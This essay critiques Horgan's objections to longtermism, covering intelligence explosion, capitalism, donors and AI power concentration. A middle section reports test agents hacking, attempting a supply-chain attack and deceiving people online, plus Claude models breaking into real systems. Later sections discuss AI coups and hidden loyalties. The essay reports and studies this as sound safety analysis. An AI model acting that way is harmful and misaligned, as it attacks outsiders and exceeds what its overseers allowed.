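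Self-improvement could begin if an AI became good enough at computer science to improve its own design. The improved system may then find further improvements. Yudkowsky used *k* for the size of each round of improvements relative to the one before. If *k* stays above 1 for long enough, the gains compound into what the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion, but if *k* is below 1, they shrink away. The table gives the total gain, rounded, for three values of *k*, assuming the first round is worth 10 points on some scale of ability.

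| *k* | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 65 | 99 |
| 1.1 | 33 | 159 | 11,639 |

The total can never pass 100 if *k* is 0.9, however many rounds there are, but it grows without limit if *k* is 1.1. After three rounds the two cases still look similar, so an observer could easily mistake one for the other. In practice, *k* would also change along the way. Yudkowsky allowed for that, and for the possibility that every stretch of rapid growth ends well short of superintelligence.

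He thought the evidence favored an explosion. Chess programs had not hit diminishing returns when they passed the best humans. Human ancestors did not need exponentially larger brains than chimpanzees to become much more intelligent. Signals travel along nerve fibers at about a millionth of the speed of light, and he saw no reason to think that the brain's software was closer to perfect than its hardware. These are decent reasons to expect that machines can go far beyond human ability. They are weaker evidence about *k*, because human engineers improved the chess programs, and a program that gets better at chess does not get better at writing chess programs.

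Yudkowsky then answered the charge that AI risk is a distraction by describing two conceivable worlds. In one, superintelligence never arrives, or the methods that control weaker AI also work on stronger AI, or any sufficiently advanced mind turns out to be kind. His institute's work was then unnecessary, and the money could have bought mosquito nets against malaria. In the other, people buy the nets and save the children, but an AI that nobody learned to control kills those children after they grow up. He said the choice depends on which world is more probable, and he thought it was the second.

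This is a better way to argue about distraction than asking what sort of people worry about AI, but besides the probability, a donor has to consider how much is at stake and how much the research would help. A 10 percent chance of the second world could justify a lot of research if the research were likely to work, but even a 90 percent chance would justify none if nothing could be done. Yudkowsky gave no estimate of how much his institute's work would improve the odds. Horgan could have pressed him for one, but instead asked whether Yudkowsky's wife believed in the Singularity.

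Ten years later, in *Should Killer Robots Have Rights?*, Horgan (2026) was still complaining of distraction. He criticized the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel for worrying about whether conscious machines might deserve rights while people are using AI to replace workers, monitor citizens and kill. He wished that Schwitzgebel and other intellectuals would denounce war instead, then admitted to being unfair and hypocritical, as he had just been writing about Proust. Schwitzgebel replied that companies will build machines that some users take for conscious persons whether or not philosophers think about it. He added that one could make the same complaint about chemists, and that scholars do most good where they have expertise. This reply defends a philosopher's choice of subject better than a donor's choice of cause, because money given to one cause can't also go to another.

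### What self-motivation means

Horgan never defined "self-motivated" in the 2022 column. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he told Stevens News, in *Is ChatGPT Going to Eat (or Save) the World?*, that he did not take seriously the prophecies of AI becoming "truly creative, smarter than us, and sentient". Those are three separate predictions, since a machine could be smarter than people at most tasks and feel nothing. Horgan now says that no one can settle whether machines are conscious, because he can't even be sure that other people are. If so, he can't take comfort in machines being unconscious, but the danger does not depend on whether they are conscious.

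Horgan describes MacAskill's fear as machines that "rise up and enslave or exterminate us". He seems to have in mind a kind of self-motivated machine that has drives such as ambition or resentment and would rebel because it wanted to be free. But the takeover that MacAskill worries about requires only a capable system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and those goals could be quite dull. A system with no wish for freedom might, if told to maximize a company's sales, learn to deceive customers and hide the deception from its owners.

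Yudkowsky had explained the difference in the 2016 interview, when Horgan asked whether superintelligences would have anything like sexual desire. He said that all human minds occupy a tiny dot in an enormous space of possible minds, and that there is no reason for an AI to want what people want. Many different goals would give it a use for matter and energy, including the matter people are made of. Horgan said he liked to think that superintelligent beings would be nonviolent, because they would realize that violence is stupid. Yudkowsky replied that an action can be stupid given a particular goal, but that the final goal itself can't be stupid. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible makes no mistake in reasoning when it turns something valuable into paperclips.

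In 2022 Horgan could fairly say that this was all theory, but there is now some evidence, much of it from a test that went wrong in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was measuring how well AI agents could hack. Its *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which reports 19 cases in 122 attempts, about one in six, where agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to deceive people. The attempts failed, and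 the institute knows of no real harm.

The Record reported that no human had told the agents to do this. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* notes that an agent sometimes went straight to the harmful method even when it had instructions for solving the task as intended.

In October AISI published a closer study of why one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. Axios had reported in August that the institute was not yet sure when the agent understood it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. If the agent mistook real people for part of the test, it was dangerously careless about checking, but it did not knowingly set out to harm them.

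The incident is poor evidence of self-motivation in Horgan's sense. The researchers gave the agents the goal of completing a hacking exercise, and nothing suggests that the agents had any other goal. The institute had also given them internet access and had not told them to stay off it. But the agents chose methods that nobody had asked for and used them against people outside the exercise. So a machine can act against people's wishes without any drives of its own, and Horgan's remark about self-motivation does not answer MacAskill's fear.

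A takeover would require much more than this, since a system would have to hold on to an unintended aim over a long period and defeat the people trying to stop it. The institute asked readers to treat the findings with caution, and saw no clear indication that the same thing would happen outside testing. Other tests have been more reassuring. Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for sabotage by four leading models working as coding assistants on safety research, and confirmed none (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). However, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents before the July test in which Claude models, also running without cyber safeguards, broke into real computer systems after a faulty setup let them onto the internet.

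### Horgan in July 2026

Horgan published his column praising Ananthaswamy's book a week before the institute's test began. He wrote that AI can be useful but that he fears its net effects "will be catastrophic". He was not worried about superintelligent robots destroying humanity, a scenario he called "sci-fi bullshit".

Horgan gave no argument for dismissing fears of autonomous machines, and parts of his own recent writing make them harder to dismiss. In the same column he marveled at how researchers trying to replicate human intelligence had solved "one seemingly insurmountable problem after another". In March he had written that killer robots, long a staple of science fiction, already exist as drones that can destroy targets on their own, and that scenarios that would have seemed like science fiction a decade earlier were now "all too real". By his own account, then, an idea's appearance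 in films is a poor guide to whether it will happen. He may still be right that superintelligence is far off or impossible, but he would need to explain what will stop the progress he admires. He expects a catastrophe caused by rich and powerful people using the AI they already have, which would not require superintelligence.

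## Capitalism, innovation and the people who control AI

Horgan's fear of rich people with AI is part of his broader criticism of capitalism, the first objection in his 2022 column. He grants that capitalism has made humanity richer, but calls it a Darwinian system with winners and losers and blames it for climate change and inequality.

### Is capitalism locked in?

MacAskill compares the present to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon cool and set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) opens with this passage and highlights his phrase for the pattern, "early plasticity, later rigidity".

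Capitalism is entrenched, but it is not yet permanent. Horgan cites communist China's adoption of capitalism as a sign of its grip, but China made the change within a generation, so the example also shows how fast a huge country can switch systems. A weaker version of his point still holds. If society's values and institutions are about to become permanent, it matters a great deal which system is dominant when that happens, and capitalism is dominant now.

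Horgan also says that MacAskill never asks whether fairer economic systems are possible, and notes that "capitalism" has no entry of its own in the book's index. The first claim is too strong, because MacAskill briefly proposes a way to answer that question. He suggests charter cities, which would have their own laws and try out different kinds of society. In a passage quoted in Quillette's *The Problems with Longtermism* (2022), he imagines Marxist, environmentalist and anarchist cities, and says that people could find out "empirically" which works best. His only evidence, however, concerns a city that grew rich by becoming more capitalist. According to Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022), the one political experiment he mentions with approval is Shenzhen, where Deng Xiaoping allowed freer markets in 1979 and average income grew two-hundredfold over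 forty years, or about 14 percent a year.

Charter cities could not test much of what Horgan objects to. A Marxist city full of volunteers, trading with capitalist neighbors, might succeed or fail for reasons that would not apply to a Marxist country. One city also could not show whether a different system would have prevented climate change.

Other reviewers did not read the book as a defense of capitalism. In Quillette, Matt Johnson complains that MacAskill is agnostic about economic systems and asks whether Marxism needs another try. The free-market institute AIER objects to his wish to stop any one culture from conquering the rest "through economic or military domination". Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* describes his worry that the first settlers in space could set rules that reproduce today's inequities far into the future. The Crooked Timber review, which finds "remarkably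 little theoretical interest in social institutions", comes closest to Horgan's critique. MacAskill is open to other economic systems, but he does not examine how the present one works.

Horgan could have made a stronger case on longtermist grounds. People who do not yet exist cannot buy anything, so no company earns money by protecting them. A firm deciding whether to release a dangerous technology has a financial reason to consider its shareholders' losses, but little reason to consider everyone else's. Investors also discount the future. If they can earn 2 percent a year elsewhere, $1 million due in a century is worth about $138,000 to them today, and $1 million due in 500 years is worth about $50. Anyone who thinks a life in 500 years counts as much as a life now should be uneasy about leaving such decisions to markets. This is a better argument for taxes, regulation and public research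 than for abolishing capitalism, because voters and central planners can neglect future people too, as the Soviet Union did when it dried up most of the Aral Sea and built the largest nuclear arsenal in history.

### The question about donors

Horgan gives no evidence for his suggestion that MacAskill spares capitalism because he raises money from the "free-market libertarians of big tech", but the question was reasonable. MacAskill had encouraged Sam Bankman-Fried, then a student, to earn money in order to give it away. Bankman-Fried became a cryptocurrency billionaire and funded the Future Fund, a longtermist grantmaker that MacAskill advised. His exchange collapsed that November, soon after the column appeared, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. "Libertarian" is a poor description of the donors as a group, though. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, for years the movement's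 largest funder, has also given heavily to the Democratic Party.

Supporting the suspicion would require evidence that the money changed what MacAskill wrote, such as a shift in his views on capitalism after the technology money arrived or passages that he cut from drafts. His silence alone could have other explanations. *What We Owe the Past*, published in the left-wing journal *Logos*, describes utilitarianism, the moral theory behind much of effective altruism, as "a philosophy of the status quo". If that is right, MacAskill would have neglected capitalism even without the donors.

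Even if influence were proven, the book's argument would still have to be judged on its merits. If Horgan treated influence as a refutation, he would be making the mistake Yudkowsky accused him of in 2016, trying to settle a factual question by examining people's motives. Influence would still matter to readers who rely on MacAskill to have searched fairly for the world's biggest problems, because a biased search can leave out problems even if every claim in the book is true.

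Horgan knows the difficulty from experience. In 2005 he took a fellowship from the Templeton Foundation, which promotes dialogue between science and religion. He says in Flux's *Science was always threatened by human limits* (2026) that the foundation was trying to buy religion more respect from scientists. He also says he wrote "really mean things" about the foundation after taking its money, and that it kept paying him.

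### The climber on the cliff

MacAskill wants innovation to continue because he thinks stopping is dangerous. He compares humanity to a climber on a cliff with no safety net, who will tire and fall if she stays where she is. In his view, a civilization may learn to make dangerous things before it learns to defend itself against them, and it should not stop at that point.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a stagnant civilization faces a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe every year. Over a thousand years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 percent. If continued innovation would make the civilization safe after a century, and the yearly risk stayed the same until then, the total would be only about 10 percent. But innovation also creates dangers. If it raised the yearly risk to 1 percent during that century, the total would be about 63 percent, the same as under stagnation.

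So the argument depends on what people invent. Horgan similarly welcomes innovation in clean energy but denies that innovation is good in itself, "especially not in the context of capitalism". He says new treatments in American medicine, for example, have raised profits without a proportional improvement in health. He makes an exception for the speed at which companies produced COVID-19 vaccines.

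The basic comparison is correct. In 2022 the United States spent about $13,500 per person on health care, or about 17 percent of GDP, and life expectancy was 77.5 years. France spent roughly half as much per person, and life expectancy there was over 82. But France is capitalist too, and French doctors use most of the same drugs and scanners. The gap is therefore stronger evidence against the way Americans organize and pay for care than against innovation or capitalism in general. Some of the gap in life expectancy also has little to do with medicine, since guns, car crashes and drug overdoses kill many Americans young. An older Horgan column, listed by Scientific American, has a similar weakness. It reports that the United States spends far more than Europe on cancer care but has a higher death rate from lung cancer, which depends heavily on how many people smoked decades earlier.

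### The End of Science and the discoveries of 2026

Horgan had been writing about stagnation long before MacAskill. In *The End of Science* he argued that scientists had already made the greatest discoveries about nature, such as evolution by natural selection, the double helix and the big bang, and that these can be made only once. He expected later researchers to fill in details and find applications, without any more "revolutions or revelations", a phrase he repeats in *Ultracrepidarianism and The End of Science* (2026). He also thought that science would never answer some questions, including how the universe began and how matter produces consciousness. Physicists who kept trying would produce what he calls ironic science, stimulating theories, such as string theory, that no experiment can test.

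Horgan's thesis covered only pure science, the attempt to understand the world for its own sake. John Brockman's introduction to Horgan's *Why I Think Science Is Ending* (1997) contrasts this with applied science, technology and medicine. MacAskill worries mostly about these applied fields. Horgan has moved closer to MacAskill's position, telling Flux that he is now struck by how little progress applied science has made as well.

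A slowdown could mean that scientists are organizing their work badly rather than running out of things to find. Experimental History's *Science will only end once we've licked all the objects* agrees with nearly everything in Horgan's book except the conclusion. If institutions are at fault, people can fix them, and MacAskill's climber might move again.

Horgan finds the end of pure science sad, but he has not treated it as a threat to human survival. In Scientific American's *Was I Wrong about “The End of Science”?* he calls himself "optimistic about what matters most" and says science and reason can help end poverty, tyranny and war. He thinks the main obstacles to peace are political, so he can accept a slowdown that alarms MacAskill.

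AI has since put the slowdown itself in doubt. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) lists results from earlier in the year, including OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. It also mentions an attempt by Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, but still describes AI models as far less capable than experienced mathematicians. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

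These are discoveries in mathematics, not a new picture of nature, so they don't undermine Horgan's central claim. String theorists lack experiments, and better proofs will not supply any. But Horgan also gave the limits of the human mind as a reason science would end, and that reason is now weaker. In "The Death of Proof" (1993), he suggested that mathematicians' growing reliance on computers was making traditional proofs obsolete. That prediction now looks more plausible, because it took a computer to check the Riemann proof. For MacAskill, the same results make stagnation less likely but bring closer the powerful AI that he fears could lock in bad values.

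### A protection racket

Horgan thinks AI is already dangerous because of the people who own it. In his July 2026 column, he says that the companies, which he calls "AI pushers", design their products to be addictive, pay experts to help replace experts, reward politicians who obey them and crush those who don't, and sell systems that "monitor, control and kill people". Each of these practices would increase the owners' power. Customers who cannot do without a product cannot easily punish its maker, and workers whom a machine can replace lose the ability to strike. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* adds an economic reason to expect a few winners: building ever larger AI takes data, computing power and money on a scale that only the biggest firms control.

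In 2023 Horgan compared AI executives to mobsters. He repeated the comparison in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* (2026), his report on a talk the linguist Emily Bender gave at his institute, writing that the executives are "promising to protect us from the threat they create". Bender co-wrote a well-known paper that likened language models to parrots and, with the sociologist Alex Hanna, *The AI Con* (2025). Bender and Hanna regard stories of AI doom as clever advertising. A company that warns that its product might kill everyone also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful and that the public should trust the "heroes" building it.

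Horgan endorses both the claim that AI doom is hype and the comparison of AI executives to mobsters running a protection racket, but the two are hard to reconcile. A protection racket needs a real threat, because the mobster can burn down the shop. If doom is only hype, the executives are running a con, and nobody needs protection. If the threat is real, they may be behaving like mobsters, but longtermists are right to be afraid. Horgan could say that the real threat is the harm companies do with the AI they already sell, but that would not explain why executives warn about machines escaping human control.

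Warnings about such machines are also much older than the companies. In a 1965 essay quoted in The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil*, I. J. Good wrote about an "ultra-intelligent machine." Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky on the subject in 2008, seven years before OpenAI existed. The physicist Stephen Hawking, who was not selling AI, was warning of the dangers by 2014. News reports of his remarks and Elon Musk's prompted the computer scientist Jaron Lanier to respond that year in *The Myth Of AI*. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of machine learning, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. The industry did not invent these warnings, although that does not make them true.

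Technology executives have not consistently found doom useful either. Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang has compared AI to a microwave oven. OpenAI's Sam Altman fits Horgan's description better. In early 2015, months before he helped found the company, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By 2024 he was writing about the coming age of intelligence without mentioning extinction. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What's going on with OpenAI's messaging*, interprets the company's later statements as reassuring investors and the public that safety will require little sacrifice and all will be well. Altman may have changed his mind, or he may have used fear while it attracted talent and dropped it when it became a nuisance. Sincere executives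 can also profit from fear, because someone who believes that AI is dangerous and that only a careful company should build it will ask the public for the same trust as a fraud would.

### Military money

Bender and Hanna also argue that AI was a military project from the start. They write that its pioneers in the 1950s, including John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Frank Rosenblatt, were developing tools that could guide administrative and eventually military systems. Horgan agrees, and calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia war profiteers. He cites a *New York Times* report that the Pentagon had just made deals with some of the largest technology companies to expand its use of AI.

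He had made the broader point in 2022, when he wrote that militarism "corrupts science" and named AI, quantum computing and neural interfaces as fields with heavy military funding. History supports his point about funding, since the US Navy paid for Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early learning machine. To show corruption, he would need more, such as evidence that military money steered researchers away from better questions or made them hide results. "War profiteer" is also a loose term for companies that earn most of their money from ordinary businesses and consumers. Horgan's worry that new American weapons set off arms races is better founded, and many longtermists share it.

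### What longtermists say about concentrated power

Horgan complained in 2022 that MacAskill seemed less worried about AI under human control than about autonomous machines. MacAskill does address human control in the book, warning in a passage quoted by Quillette that advanced AI could entrench the values of "a single individual" or "the elites of a political party". He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that nobody should lock in today's Western values either.

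Longtermists have since given the subject much more attention. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how a small group might use AI to seize a country. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, but a leader might replace them with AI systems loyal only to him. Developers might also build secret loyalties into systems they sell to a government, or keep the most powerful systems for themselves. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies train AI to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders inspect it for hidden loyalties, and that no group have sole access to the strongest models.

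*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a slower danger. Companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over those roles, this dependence weakens, and people could lose influence without anyone plotting against them. This danger is closer to Horgan's complaint, because ordinary competition between firms would be enough to cause it.

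This work answers the charge that longtermists think only about rebellious robots, but it answers much less of what Horgan says about capitalism. The people he fears mostly grow richer legally, through lobbying, layoffs and government contracts, and guarding against a sudden, illegal coup would not prevent that.

The research also poses a problem for Horgan, because Davidson and colleagues' worst cases require AI that can do the work of an army and a civil service. Such AI is far closer to the superintelligence he dismisses than to a chatbot. If AI stays weaker than that, rulers and billionaires will still need other people, which will limit how much power they can gather. Longtermists face a different problem, because much of their safety research aims to make AI do what its developers intend. If that research succeeds and nobody else has a say in those intentions, it will have made the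 people Horgan worries about more powerful.
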